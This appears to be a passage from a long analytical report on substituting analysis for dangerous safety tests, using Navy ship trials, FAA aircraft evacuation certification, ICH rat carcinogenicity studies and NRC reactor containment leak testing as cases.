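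It is harder to say whether the Navy was wrong to postpone. If everyone agrees that a system needs work, it makes sense to improve it before paying for a test. In the brake example, too, the test was worth nothing once a defect was likely enough to justify a redesign anyway. The models could also have been wrong. SeaRAM had shot down two supersonic targets in a test in December 2015, though with a newer missile than the LCS carried. Gilmore also said that the Navy had trouble modelling the radars on both variants because it lacked the manufacturers' technical data.

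Postponing the test would have been easier to defend if the Navy had acted as though SeaRAM had failed it. The Navy partly did, by planning for larger warships to protect the LCS in dangerous waters. But it also chose SeaRAM to replace the air-defence system on the Freedom variant, and decided not to test the older system. DOT&E expected that crews would therefore go five to ten years without knowing what their air defences could do. Gilmore warned that they would probably discover any problems while under attack. A crew that knows how a system fails can change tactics or stay closer to a better-armed ship, even if nobody can fix the system yet. In its fiscal 2020 report, DOT&E said the Navy had still neither funded nor run the air-defence tests.

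The Navy handled another cancelled test more openly. It wanted to fire the Independence variant's gun at slow, low-flying aircraft such as drones, but early tests showed that the aiming system could not reliably track some targets. The test ranges also required safety distances too large for realistic live firing. The programme cancelled the remaining firings and conceded that the ship was unlikely to hit some of these targets consistently until it had a better tracking system.

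### The carrier that went through its trial

The Navy was also reluctant to hold a shock trial on USS Gerald R. Ford, the first of a new class of aircraft carriers, mainly because it would delay the ship's first deployment. The Navy wanted to test the second carrier, John F. Kennedy, several years later instead, but senior Pentagon officials insisted on testing Ford. There was a good technical reason to test the first ship. Stackley told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Navy had put into one carrier the new technology it had originally meant to spread over three.

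The Navy ran the trial in the summer of 2021, with three charges of about 40,000 pounds each. It reported that Ford had withstood all of them, then took the ship in for several months of planned maintenance and repairs.

Someone can worry about a deployment date and still have complete confidence in a ship, so the dispute over Ford was weaker evidence of a problem with the ship than the decision to stop testing Milwaukee was. Ford cost about $13bn, more than 20 times as much as an LCS, so price alone cannot explain why the Navy stopped early on Milwaukee. The large amount of unhardened equipment on the LCS is a more likely explanation. If so, the Navy made the trial harder to complete when it chose the design, years before anyone had to decide whether to fire the third shot.

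### Making a dangerous test safer

There are several options between running a dangerous test in full and cancelling it. The simplest is to make the test less severe, as the Navy did with Jackson. This works best as a first step. Jackson's results gave Gilmore enough confidence to order a more severe trial on another ship, Milwaukee, but the two ships are different variants with different hulls, so even a completed trial on Milwaukee would not have shown how Jackson would respond above 50%. Preparing the system for the test also reduces the danger, but it makes the system less typical. Jackson went into its trial with some systems removed and others strengthened, so its results apply fully only to ships with the same changes.

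Taking people off the system protects them but not the equipment. The self-defence test ship lets the Navy fire at realistic targets without endangering a crew. But tests on an empty ship cannot show how sailors would respond to damage, and many safety claims depend partly on what people do. Fort Worth's damage trial, for example, was largely about what the crew could do with the firefighting and repair systems on board.

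Engineers can also test surrogate hardware, such as a spare pump or a section of hull, and destroy it if necessary. The Navy used surrogate tests in its 2019 assessment of the LCS. These tests are good for finding weak components, but equipment may behave differently once it is installed in a ship and connected to everything else. The Navy had trouble modelling this in the shock trials. A Navy review team found a similar problem with the LCS programme's minehunting equipment, where relying on tests ashore had given "a false sense" of how mature the system was.

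A test can also proceed in steps, as shock trials already do, with rules set beforehand for when to stop. For Milwaukee, the Navy might have agreed to go on to the third shot unless a hardened system stayed out of action for more than an hour, the strain on the hull passed a set limit, or somebody was seriously hurt. The ship did better than expected in the first two shots, so under a rule like this the trial might well have gone on to the third. If the Navy had stopped the trial under the rule, everyone would at least have known which measurement was responsible.

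The rule should also specify in advance what people may claim after an early stop, normally only that the system passed the last step it completed. Whoever is in charge still needs the power to stop for an unforeseen danger. But they should have to say what they saw during the test that changed their mind, because they already had a general fear of damage when they agreed to begin.

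## Replacing a test with analysis and earlier data

The Navy replaced one explosion on one ship with a computer model. Aircraft manufacturers have long used calculations in place of an evacuation test, in which everyone aboard a full airliner has to get out within 90 seconds through half of its exits. They have done this for much longer than the Navy, and often enough to show how reliable a substitute remains as it ages.

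### The 90-second test

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring evacuation tests from airlines in 1965 and from manufacturers in 1967. The tests originally had a two-minute limit. According to *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification*, part of a 1993 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the FAA cut the limit to 90 seconds because escape slides had improved.

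In an aircraft evacuation test, volunteers fill every seat, and bags, pillows and blankets lie in the aisles. Only one exit in each pair is usable, and neither the crew nor the passengers know which. The test begins when the normal lights go out and ends when the last person has both feet on the ground. Under 1995 draft guidance in the FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Emergency Evacuation Subcommittee; Performance Standards Working Group*, if a manufacturer wants 440 seats but only 420 people get out in time, for example, the FAA may give it credit for at most 420.

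The result therefore affects how many tickets an airline can sell. *FAA Evacuation Standards* (1993), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that a 60-second limit would require aircraft to have more or larger exits and carry fewer passengers.

Some volunteers get hurt in airplane evacuation demonstrations, even though they know there is no fire. Seven demonstrations between 1972 and 1980 injured 166 of 2,571 participants (6.5%), and twelve between 1981 and 1991 injured 212 of 3,761 (5.6%). The average across all 19 was about 20 injured people per test. *Emergency Evacuation of Commercial Airplanes* (2000), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites research showing that most such injuries are minor.

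A test of a wide-body aircraft could cost $2m or more. Manufacturers told OTA that this was insignificant compared with the cost of the whole programme, and that they wanted alternatives because of the risk of serious injury. That is believable, but they also stood to benefit from avoiding tests, because a test can fail with FAA observers on board, while a company can check a calculation privately before showing it to the regulator.

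### How a calculation replaces the volunteers

From 1967, the FAA accepted analysis in place of a repeat test if a manufacturer rearranged the cabin or increased the number of seats by no more than 5%. In 1978, because of injuries in the tests, it removed the 5% limit from the rule and accepted a combination of analysis and tests more widely. It had first proposed to allow analysis alone, but decided there might be too little test data to analyze a completely new model. The 5% limit seems to have stayed in the FAA's guidance longer, since the NTSB dates its removal to a policy change in 1998.

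The calculation treats each exit separately:

T = P + (n − 1) × t

Here *T* is the total time for the exit, *P* is the time from the starting signal until the first person reaches the ground, *n* is the number of people using the exit, and *t* is the average time between one person and the next. *P* includes the time for the crew to react, the door to open and the slide to inflate, plus any hesitation by the first person to jump. Analysts take *P* and *t* from films of earlier tests. The aircraft passes if *T* is below 90 seconds at every exit.

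The draft guidance gives figures from the certification test of the Boeing 757-200. The last column applies the formula to them.

| Door | Preparation (seconds) | People per minute | Seconds per person | Most people in 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | 8.1 | 70.8 | 0.847 | 97 |
| 2, left | 11.8 | 68.7 | 0.873 | 90 |
| 4, left | 10.0 | 52.0 | 1.154 | 70 |

Suppose a manufacturer designs a new aircraft with the same rear door and expects 65 people to use that door. The formula gives about 84 seconds, so the door passes. If each person took 10% longer, the time would be 91 seconds and the door would fail. Small errors in *t* matter because the formula multiplies them by the length of the queue.

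The draft guidance described average rates as conservative because manufacturers could have used the best rate on record. One group on the FAA's advisory committee correctly objected that an average is not conservative. If results vary evenly around the average, about half of all real tests would be slower. The draft also called for at least nine seconds to spare, but manufacturers would add up the spare time at all the exits. On an aircraft with four exits in use, a little over two seconds at each would be enough, which is much less than the 10% margin that nine seconds suggests.

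This approach works only if figures from one aircraft apply to another, so the manufacturer has to argue that the new aircraft resembles the tested one in every respect that affects how people get out. Under the draft, it would have had to supply drawings comparing the two, match the dimensions of any new door to those of a tested one, and give reasons for leaving out any test that seemed relevant. But an argument from similarity can cover only the differences that somebody has thought of, and the formula leaves out some of those.

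In 1984, for example, Boeing proposed to take one of the 747's five pairs of main exits out of use and reduce the maximum number of passengers from 550 to 440. A regional FAA office approved the change on the basis of analysis. Each pair of exits would still serve 110 people, so the calculated evacuation time stayed the same. However, some neighbouring exits would now be more than 60 feet apart, and the formula did not account for how far people have to walk.

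Flight attendants' unions protested, and at a congressional hearing in June 1985 the head of the FAA, Donald Engen, said he disapproved of closing the exits. In 1989 the FAA prohibited manufacturers and airlines from increasing the distance between exits beyond 60 feet. Boeing complained that the Lockheed L-1011 already had larger gaps and could keep flying. Boeing's point about consistency is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the extra distance is harmless.

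### The MD-11

On 26 October 1991 McDonnell Douglas held two evacuation tests of the MD-11, a wide-body airliner, to raise its maximum number of passengers from 399 to 410. The tests injured 47 people, and both evacuations took longer than the 90-second limit. Dorothy Myles, whom the company had paid $49 to take part, tripped at the top of a slide and fell head first. The fall paralysed her from the neck down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Alters the Rules for MD-11 Safety Test*, she sued the company, alleging that nobody had told her about 28 injuries in the first test a few hours earlier.

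If each test had about 410 volunteers, the injury rate was just under 6%, which was normal, but Myles's injury was unusually severe. The conditions were also harsher than usual because the FAA had insisted on complete darkness outside the aircraft and flight attendants from different countries coordinated poorly.

McDonnell Douglas refused to repeat the test. Its staff also told OTA that California's workplace safety agency would not allow another test using slides in total darkness. The company instead ran ten smaller tests, with 100 people each, to measure how fast people could get through doors without slides, and used the results to propose a limit of 62 seconds. In December 1992 it had volunteers run out of the doors onto level platforms, and they got out in 56 seconds. The whole programme caused four very minor injuries, whereas past experience suggested there would be a fracture or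 two. The FAA accepted the result.

Anthony Broderick, the FAA official responsible for certification, called the risk of running the old test "nuts". He said the 62-second limit left nearly 15 seconds for opening the doors and inflating the slides, and about 15 for hesitation. C. O. Miller, formerly the government's chief accident investigator, objected that people often stop when they look down a slide, which they have no reason to do at a platform.

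The 15-second allowance for hesitation has to cover everyone in the queue, so if 100 people use a door, each gets 0.15 seconds. That may be enough, because people behind the first jumper can see that the slide works, but the platform test could not confirm this. If the aircraft failed in 1991 because people were slow at the slides, the new test also left out the step that caused the failure.

The platform test was still much better evidence than a calculation alone. It used a full cabin and a real crew, so it could show whether the flight attendants sent people to the right doors, which is hard to calculate. McDonnell Douglas also used it to compare procedures and concluded that nine flight attendants could manage the cabin instead of ten. The test's weakness was that McDonnell Douglas, which had failed the original test twice, also worked out the pass mark for the replacement. The FAA had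 to approve that figure, but it would have been better if someone else had derived it.

### The objections of crews and pilots

The FAA's advisory committee spent several years considering when analysis should be enough. Its working group concluded in January 1993 that manufacturers should run full tests only when they lacked approved data to support an analysis. Flight attendants and pilots dissented. The committee then voted seven to seven on more detailed draft guidance, and in February 1996 a Boeing official who helped lead the committee sent the draft to the FAA without an agreement.

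The Association of Flight Attendants argued that the calculation treats each part of an evacuation separately, although success depends on how well the crew distributes people among the exits. Based on the figures above, ten unexpected people at the 757's rear door would add almost 12 seconds. The working group replied that a manufacturer would have to show that a similar cabin, with similar crew duties, had already passed a full test or an equivalent one.

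The Air Line Pilots Association thought terms such as "sufficient data" were so vague that manufacturers could use data from only loosely related aircraft. The working group conceded that the terms were open to interpretation, but said other paragraphs made them more specific and the FAA would judge each case. How well this works depends on how well the FAA can check the data. Another group of pilots wanted a period in which manufacturers would run analyses and full tests side by side.

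The working group also argued on statistical grounds that averages from several earlier tests should give a better estimate of how quickly people leave an aircraft than a full demonstration, which is a single trial. One success shows little, as the rule of three implies, and OTA agreed that nobody could attach a margin of error to a single test. However, averaging gives a more precise figure for the earlier aircraft, and that figure may still be wrong for the new one.

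The draft also told manufacturers to scrutinise data from failed demonstrations in case the failure had biased them, but it gave no such warning about successful ones. Slow results were therefore more likely than fast ones to be left out of the average. OTA could not check how reliable the averages were because Boeing and McDonnell Douglas gave it incomplete data.

The NTSB defended full evacuation demonstrations in a 1998 letter to the FAA. It said they had exposed inadequate slide designs, which manufacturers then corrected, and had led to changes in the number and position of cabin crew. Averages from older aircraft could not have revealed a fault in a new slide, although a separate test of the slide might have.

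### What the auditors found in 2020

Auditors at the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent agency, later reviewed how the substitution had worked. *FAA's Process for Updating Its Aircraft Evacuation Standards Lacks Data Collection* (2020) draws on reports of 43 full demonstrations and 29 analyses that manufacturers completed between 1966 and 2017.

| Decade | Full demonstrations | Analyses |
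|---|---|---|
| 1960s (from 1966) | 7 | 0 |
| 1970s | 9 | 1 |
| 1980s | 13 | 6 |
| 1990s | 7 | 10 |
| 2000s | 5 | 3 |
| 2010s (to 2017) | 2 | 9 |

If each of the 29 analyses replaced a full demonstration, and people would have been hurt at the earlier rates, the analyses spared 500 to 600 people an injury. That is a real benefit, even if most of the injuries would have been bruises and scrapes.

Manufacturers used 19 of the analyses to increase the number of seats. Boeing, for example, raised the 777's maximum from 440 passengers to 550 by adding a pair of exits and analysing data from an earlier demonstration. It therefore did not test whether the additional 110 people would get out in time.

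Some of the data were decades old. In 2018 the FAA certified a model based partly on a 1974 demonstration. The auditors also found that the FAA had certified six of the ten most common aircraft in the 2017 US fleet by analysis, and that four of those analyses relied on data at least ten years old. When the FAA approved a version of the Airbus A320 in 2015, the main demonstration dated from 1987, although Airbus had added a partial test in 2014.

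In one case, a manufacturer used figures about 12 years old to show that people could get out through a door in under 90 seconds. Figures about three years old were also available, and when the auditors used those, the door failed. The auditors did not explain the difference. Passengers may have become slower, or the two groups of volunteers may have differed. Either way, the door passed because the manufacturer chose the older figures. FAA guidance from 2012 calls for the most conservative data collected, so if it applied to this door, the manufacturer should have used the newer figures.

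The auditors found that ten models had passed on inaccurate data or with some people's times left out. In a 1996 demonstration, flight attendants searched the cabin before leaving and still got out within 90 seconds. The manufacturer excluded their times from analyses in 1998 and 2011 because the search had lengthened the evacuation, and this made the exits look faster. It had some justification, since crews are not supposed to search the cabin in an unplanned emergency, but it should have estimated how long the attendants would have taken without the search.

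The FAA could not easily notice any of this because manufacturers kept most of the data and considered them proprietary. When the auditors asked for the reports, the FAA had to get most of them from the companies. In 2018 it had told a passengers' group that manufacturers had run full tests with all rows 28 inches apart, citing the Boeing 737-300 and the Airbus A320 as examples. The reports showed wider spacing in both aircraft. Of the 30 reports that mentioned spacing, only one described a test with all rows at 28 inches.

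### The FAA's defence

In its written reply, the FAA said that the Office of Inspector General had overstated the importance of the 90-second test, which was a benchmark under fixed conditions and did not represent all accidents. FAA officials also told the auditors that smoke could injure volunteers and that a standard test has to be repeatable. These are good reasons to leave smoke out. But repeatability also requires keeping the conditions the same from one test to the next, and the FAA did not fully do this, as the darkness at the MD-11 test showed.

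The benchmark argument offers a limited defence of old data. If the only purpose is to compare two cabin designs, it may be fairer to use the same volunteers' speeds for both, however old the measurements are. But the rule requires an analysis to give a result equivalent to a full demonstration of the new model, and a manufacturer running that demonstration now would have to recruit present-day volunteers. The average American's weight rose by more than 30 pounds between 1960 and 2016, and the FAA had not studied passengers' characteristics since 2004. Its 2004 study found that girth did not meaningfully slow people leaving their seats, but did not cover larger passengers in tightly spaced rows.

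The FAA also pointed out that most people survive accidents, and credited less flammable cabins, better seats and floor lighting, which give passengers more time to escape. A slow evacuation may therefore be less dangerous than it was in 1967. This might justify a longer time limit if the FAA openly proposed one, but it is not evidence that a particular aircraft meets the current limit.

The time an actual evacuation takes does not prove whether the aircraft would pass or fail the test, because the conditions differ. The Office of Inspector General reviewed 40 accident and incident reports and found usable times in only seven, ranging from 57 seconds to about five minutes. In the five accidents among those seven, the evacuation took longer than 90 seconds. However, the test begins with a clear signal to a crew that is expecting one, whereas a real crew may first have to find out what has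 happened. The evacuation of American Airlines Flight 383 in 2016 took 2 minutes 11 seconds. The flight attendants could not reach the cockpit, and an engine was still running when passengers began to leave. The number of usable exits may also differ from the test, and passengers who see no danger may take their time.

Computer simulations need the same caution. ScienceAlert's *The Most Efficient Way to Evacuate a Plane, According to Science* describes a 2026 study in which simulated evacuations of an Airbus A320 took between 141 and 218.5 seconds. The researchers assumed that both engines were on fire and the overwing exits were unusable, so these figures do not show that the A320 would fail its certification test either.

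Analysts can still check the formula's inputs against real evacuations. Accident investigators sometimes record how long a door took to open, how quickly a slide inflated and how many people left by each exit. If doors in real accidents regularly took five seconds longer to prepare than in tests, that would be a reason to change P, whatever the total evacuation time was. The FAA did not collect such data systematically. It also saw little point in measuring how much carry-on bags slow people down, because it already knew that they cause delay and the research could injure volunteers. But that knowledge doesn't establish whether bags add three seconds or thirty, and passengers took bags or tried to in 12 of the 40 cases.

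### Since the audit

The FAA agreed in 2020 to collect evacuation data regularly and to keep a record of the critical data from manufacturers' tests and analyses. In 2024, Congress also required the FAA by law to study how passengers' age, size, luggage and seating affect evacuations, and to finish by May 2025.

Flying's *Senator Pushes FAA to Examine Aircraft Evacuation Rules* reports that in 2025 Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the FAA how long three recent evacuations had taken and how many passengers had carried bags. One was in Denver, where a witness thought people had needed 10 or 15 minutes to get off the plane. The study was still unfinished in May 2026, a year after its deadline, when Duckworth and Senator Tammy Baldwin wrote to the FAA again.

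Their second letter was mainly about cabin crew. According to CBS News' *Sens. Duckworth, Baldwin call on FAA to study impact of reduced flight*, the FAA had approved a minimum of seven flight attendants in 2025 for American Airlines' Boeing 787-9P, which has eight exit doors. The FAA said at the time that this version had fewer seats than the airline's other 787s and that the agency had watched American complete evacuation demonstrations with seven attendants. American said it normally assigned eight to ten.

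An airline's demonstration usually involves no passengers. The crew has 15 seconds to open the assigned exits and inflate the slides. The senators also wrote that Boeing had certified the 787 by analysing earlier twin-aisle aircraft and had never put it through a full evacuation test. If so, the FAA approved the smaller crew although no one had ever evacuated a full 787 in a test, even with eight attendants. Each decision may have been reasonable, but the approval of the smaller crew relied on a certification that had itself used analysis in place of a test.

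A proposal to survey passengers followed in July 2026. The survey could show how much today's passengers differ from the volunteers in older tests, but someone would still have to measure how fast such passengers can get out of a plane.

### What an acceptable substitute needs

The aircraft case suggests four conditions for replacing a test with analysis. The first is that the new design is similar to the one already tested. The manufacturer should list the differences and explain why each one doesn't matter. If it can't explain one, it should test that part, as Airbus did in its partial test of the A320 in 2014 and McDonnell Douglas did with its platforms. A list of common features is less useful, because the 747 with four pairs of exits had nearly everything in common with the 747 with five. The same applies to AI developers who rely on an earlier model's results.

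The data also have to be current. An argument from similarity can weaken as new versions of an aircraft differ more from the tested one, or as the people who use the aircraft change. The second is easier to miss because it can happen without any change to the design. The platform tests showed that the data can be kept up to date without injuring many people.

Someone other than the manufacturer should hold the data. The company can still run the tests and do the calculation, but the regulator needs the complete results, including failures and tests that the company chose not to use. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a favourable figure is typical. The regulator should have the data even if they are commercially secret, though secrecy is a reason to restrict who else sees them.

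Finally, the approval should have an expiry date, which is a simple *reopening condition*. An organisation sets a reopening condition when it drops a test, choosing an event or date that will oblige it to look at the question again. The FAA had no limit on the age of the data in an analysis. But an old analysis can become more important over time, because airlines can add seats up to the certified maximum without going through certification again. The average Boeing 737-800 in US service had 153 seats in 2005 and 166 in 2017, against a maximum of 189, and airlines were also filling more of their seats.

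Expiry would not have to ground any aircraft. The manufacturer could repeat the calculation with recent figures, or run a partial test if there were none. If the new result was worse, the FAA could lower the maximum number of seats, as it already can when too few volunteers get out in time. Ten years would be a reasonable first limit, with an earlier review if new tests or real evacuations showed people taking longer at the doors.

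## Trying out the replacement before giving up the test

During the dispute over aircraft evacuations, one group of pilots wanted manufacturers to run analyses and full tests side by side for a while. Drug regulators did almost the same thing with a two-year cancer study in rats. US nuclear regulators also estimated how much safety would be lost before they let power companies test reactor buildings less often, but they had to rely mainly on a risk model.

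### The two-year rat study

A company developing a drug that people will take for six months or more usually has to investigate whether the drug could cause cancer. Under a 1997 guideline called S1B, the company would give the drug to rats for two years and look for tumours. It would also run either a two-year study in mice or a six-month study in genetically modified mice. The guideline comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical rules.

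An analysis of 182 drugs from 13 companies suggested that many of the rat results were predictable. The two-year study was negative for 82% of the drugs that had caused no worrying tissue changes in shorter rat studies, did not disturb hormones and had passed tests for genetic damage. The analysts doubted that the tumours seen with the other 18% were relevant to people. But they already knew the results, and it is fairly easy to find a rule that fits known results. In August 2013 ICH therefore announced a trial in which companies would make their predictions before seeing the results.

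The regulators' account of the trial is by Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues (2024), in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study*. While its own rat study was still running, each company predicted the result from other evidence and put its drug in one of four categories:

- Category 1: very likely to cause cancer in people, so the label would carry a warning whatever happened to the rats.
- Category 2: uncertain, so the rat study is worth running.
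- Category 3a: very likely to cause tumours in rats, but through a mechanism that does not matter in people.
- Category 3b: very unlikely to cause tumours in rats or people.

The rat study would be unnecessary in every category except 2. In category 3a, everyone would expect the tumours and discount them.

Regulators from the European Union, the United States and Japan, later joined by Canada and Switzerland, judged each prediction independently, without knowing the company or the drug. When a rat study ended, the regulators classified its result before looking at the prediction. They had also decided that they needed at least 20 drugs placed in category 3a or 3b by at least one regulator.

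The blinding was imperfect. Companies wrote 60% of the predictions between 13 and 18 months into the rat study, when their staff could have known how some of the animals were doing. The regulators excluded one submission that contained interim results, and in 2016 they moved the deadline from 18 months to 14.

### How good the predictions were

Companies submitted 49 predictions by the end of 2017, and 45 of them had usable results. The table uses the regulators' categories. "Equivocal" means treated rats had somewhat more tumours but the link to the drug was unclear.

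| Regulators' category | Tumours | No tumours | Equivocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 3a | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 3b | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 24 | 8 |

Companies had put 31 of the 45 drugs in category 3a or 3b. At least one regulator agreed in 24 of those cases, and all the regulators agreed in 12. Bourcier and colleagues concluded that companies could have skipped those 12 rat studies, about 27% of the total. The true share may be lower, because companies chose which drugs to submit and ICH had said it especially wanted drugs in those two categories. Two of the 12 also date from an early phase when the regulators recorded a single category even if they disagreed.

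In category 3b, 11 of the 12 drugs caused no clear tumours. But across all 45 drugs, 32 (71%) caused no clear tumours, so a regulator who predicted that result every time would have been right 71% of the time. The predictions probably improved on that, but 12 drugs are too few to measure by how much.

The one clear miss was case 122, a heart disease drug that the company and every regulator had put in category 3b. It caused cancer of the uterus in rats at about twice the exposure expected in patients. The rats' uteruses had become heavier in the six-month study, but nobody had recognised this as a risk factor. Under the new approach, the company would have skipped the two-year study and nobody would have seen the tumours. Bourcier and colleagues thought that further research was needed on whether the drug would cause cancer in women.

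The miss rate among the 12 drugs on which everyone agreed was about 8% (one miss), but with so few cases, the 95% upper bound is about 34%, calculated in the same way as the rule of three.

The regulators also made mistakes in the other direction. They expected all 12 drugs in category 3a to cause tumours in rats, and five did not. This matters less, because they would have excused the drugs from the study either way. The tumours nobody had predicted are more worrying. An insomnia drug, case 139, was expected to affect the liver and one type of thyroid cell. Instead, some rats developed leukaemia and others had cancer in a different type of thyroid cell. The regulators did not change their view of the risk to people, because these tumours appeared only at 66 and 72 times the expected human exposure. That is a good reason, but they decided the tumours were unimportant only after seeing them.

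In seven cases the company wanted to skip the rat study and all the regulators thought it necessary. Four of those studies found no tumours. Bourcier and colleagues did not count these four as wasted, because a negative result also settles a real doubt. This is reasonable, but it means no result could have shown that the regulators were asking for too many studies.

The companies, which had money at stake, read the unclear results more favourably than the regulators did. Of the eight studies that the regulators called equivocal, the companies had reported seven as negative. As with the evacuation data, someone other than the manufacturer needed to see the full results.

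The trial also compared the predictions with results in rats, not with cancer in people. Even perfect predictions would have shown only that the replacement was as good as the rat study, which has well-known limitations.

### The rule that followed

ICH published an addendum, S1B(R1), in August 2022. It lets a company argue from other evidence that a two-year rat study would add nothing. According to Bourcier and colleagues, the argument is strongest when:

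- scientists understand the drug's biological target well, and it has no known link to cancer;
- the drug has no worrying effects on other targets;
- the six-month rat study shows no unexplained tissue growth or damage;
- the drug doesn't disturb hormones or reproductive organs, or the company can explain why the effect doesn't matter in people;
- tests for genetic damage are negative;
- the drug doesn't affect the immune system.

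A serious concern about any one of these can be enough to require the rat study, unless further experiments resolve it. A drug with a new kind of target needs stronger evidence. In one such case, the company could show that rats had tolerated 54 times the human exposure for six months without worrying changes. In another, the company had a two-year rat study of a similar drug whose development it had abandoned.

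Because of case 122, regulators now treat a change in the weight of reproductive organs as a possible warning. This correction is sensible and would presumably have caught the drug in that case. But ICH wrote the new rule after seeing all 45 results, so testing how well it works would take a new set of predictions.

Bassan, Steigerwalt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a pragmatic consensus procedure supporting the ICH S1B(R1) weight of evidence*, aimed to give companies a common way to make the argument. Bourcier and colleagues wanted regulators to track how companies use the addendum and how often the regulators agree with each other. These records would be useful, but they could not reveal another case like case 122, because a company that skips the rat study has no result to compare with its prediction. Regulators could get some of these results by still requiring the study for a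 few randomly chosen eligible drugs.

### Leak tests of reactor buildings

A nuclear reactor's containment is the nearly airtight structure around it, built to hold in radioactive material after an accident. In a whole-building leak test, the operator shuts down the reactor, pumps air into the containment and measures how much escapes, usually over about a day. Operators also run local leak tests on valves, seals, airlocks and cable openings.

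A US regulation called Appendix J has required both since March 1973. Operators originally had to run three whole-building tests every ten years. That frequency came from "conservative, engineering judgment", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now enforces the regulation. Pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, are typically allowed to lose up to 0.1% of their containment air a day, compared with 1% for boiling-water reactors.

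In 1995 the NRC published *Performance-Based Containment Leak-Test Program*, in which Dey, Skoblar and colleagues studied whether operators could test less often. They estimated that one whole-building test every ten years would save about 83% of the remaining cost, with an "imperceptible" increase in risk. The NRC had already estimated in *Item A-23* that tightening the rules would cost each operator about $0.5m a year and do little to reduce risk.

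Dey and colleagues first asked what a whole-building test can find that local tests miss. They looked at about 180 test reports from 110 reactors, covering some 770 years of operation. Only five tests, or about 3%, failed because of a leak that local tests could not find. All five leaks were slightly over the limit.

The next step was to estimate the harm from such a leak. For the Surry plant in Virginia, the NRC's risk model gave an expected radiation dose from accidents of 31 person-rem a year, totaled across everyone exposed. Leakage accounted for about 0.05% of that, even if the containment always leaked at ten times its limit. Nearly all the risk came from accidents in which the containment broke open or radioactive material bypassed it, and a pinhole makes little difference in those accidents.

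A simplified version of the calculation shows why the longer interval looked safe. Suppose hidden leaks start at random times and last until the next whole-building test. If 3% of tests done about three years apart find a hidden leak, the chance of one on any given day is about 1.5%. With ten years between tests, it is about 4.5%. If each of these leaks were ten times the limit, the extra three percentage points would add 3% of 0.05%, or about 0.0015%, to the plant's total risk.

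Testing less often also has a safety benefit. Dey and colleagues cite a study by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, of 436 mishaps at reactors that were shut down. Leak testing had contributed to seven of them. The estimated benefit of avoiding such mishaps was about as large as the estimated harm from leaks going unnoticed for longer.

### How much added risk is acceptable

After the NRC changed Appendix J in September 1995, an operator whose building had done well in recent tests could wait ten years for the next one. According to EPRI, many operators began asking for a one-time extension to 15 years in about 2001. The industry's guidance, NEI (2007), then covered intervals of more than ten years as a regular arrangement.

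By then the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 gave a general method for deciding how much risk a change may add. Its two measures are how often the reactor core would be damaged and how often a large amount of radioactivity would escape before people nearby could evacuate. The NRC (1997) described draft baselines of one in 10,000 a year for core damage and one in 100,000 a year for a large early release. Each increase in risk had to be small, and so did the cumulative increase. The limit on the cumulative increase prevents an operator from making a dangerous change in many harmless-looking steps.

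A leak test has almost no effect on whether the core melts, so the relevant limit is the one on large releases. Under the guide, an increase of less than one in ten million a year counts as very small. An increase of up to one in a million may be acceptable if the plant's total stays below one in 100,000.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor has two chances in 100,000 each year of an accident that melts the core but leaves the containment standing. The chance that the containment has a large hidden hole is 0.1%, and testing it a third as often raises this to 0.3%. The yearly chance of a core melt while there is such a hole then rises by 0.2% of two in 100,000, a very small increase of four in 100 million.

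The answer depends heavily on the 0.1%. About 180 tests had found no large leak that local tests cannot detect, and by the rule of three this supports only the claim that the chance of one is below about 1.7%. If the chance were 1.7% and then tripled, the change would add nearly seven in ten million a year. The NRC could still allow that increase, but it would no longer count as very small. To get a lower figure, engineers have to argue that a large hole would almost always be noticed in some other way. They may well be right, but the leak tests alone don't establish it.

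### Weaknesses in the leak model

Large holes matter much more than the average leak. A pressurised-water reactor that lost 200% to 400% of its containment air a day could be several times as dangerous as the model's baseline. At Surry, 200% a day corresponds to a hole about 3.6 inches across.

The data on the size of leaks were poor. Among 42 failed whole-building tests in an NRC database, about 55% had no leak size recorded, usually because the leak was too large for the instruments. Most of these leaks were through individual valves or seals and had been found by local tests, and a second valve often limited the total leakage. Even so, Dey and colleagues acknowledged that the missing figures made it hard to estimate the effect of running the local tests less often.

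The whole-building test also checks the local tests. In 1990 it revealed a small leak at Sequoyah 2 in Tennessee that a faulty local test had missed, and in 1991 it found a small leak in a hatch seal that had passed its local test at Braidwood 1 in Illinois. But in December 1990 a test at Dresden 2, also in Illinois, found a valve leaking so badly that the containment was losing 24.5% of its air a day, about 20 times the pass mark. Dey and colleagues evidently did not count this leak among their five cases, presumably because a local test could have found it. Excluding it for that reason is fair only if somebody would have run the local test properly.

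Finally, the simple calculation assumes that leaks are equally likely every year. If rust or worn seals become more common as buildings age, results from the 1980s will make long intervals look safer than they are. At the North Anna plant in Virginia, Dey and colleagues could explain at most 26% of the variation in how long valves and similar parts lasted between repairs. But they found that a part that had leaked once had about a 34% chance of leaking again at one of the next two shutdowns.

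That finding supports testing unreliable parts more often than reliable ones. For example, the operator of the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi proposed testing a part every two years if it had failed its last test or passed only once. It would wait five years after two passes in a row and ten years after three. Local tests therefore continue between whole-building tests, and inspectors look for visible damage to the building.

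French operators already tested the whole building only once every ten years, but with two extra precautions. First, instruments monitored the air in the containment while the reactor was running, and if they detected a large enough leak, the operator had to find it within days or shut down. Second, if a building used up more than 75% of its remaining margin between two tests and nobody could find and fix the cause, the next test had to follow within five years.

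The NRC decided not to require continuous monitoring. Dey and colleagues estimated that it would cost $0.5m to $1m and could reduce risk by almost nothing. Monitoring works at low pressure and only detects leaks that are open to the air inside the building, so it could not fully replace the pressure test. However, it can detect a valve that somebody has left open, and a pressure test ten years later is not much use for finding that.

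### When each kind of check is possible

The drug regulators compared predictions with results, so they could discover a warning sign that nobody had thought of. A risk model cannot reveal such a sign, because it includes only the failures its builders already know about. The leak model's main figures also came from the test it was used to cut back. 110 reactors produce about 33 results a year when each is tested three times every ten years, but about seven when each is tested once every 15 years, so it takes much longer to notice that a figure is wrong.

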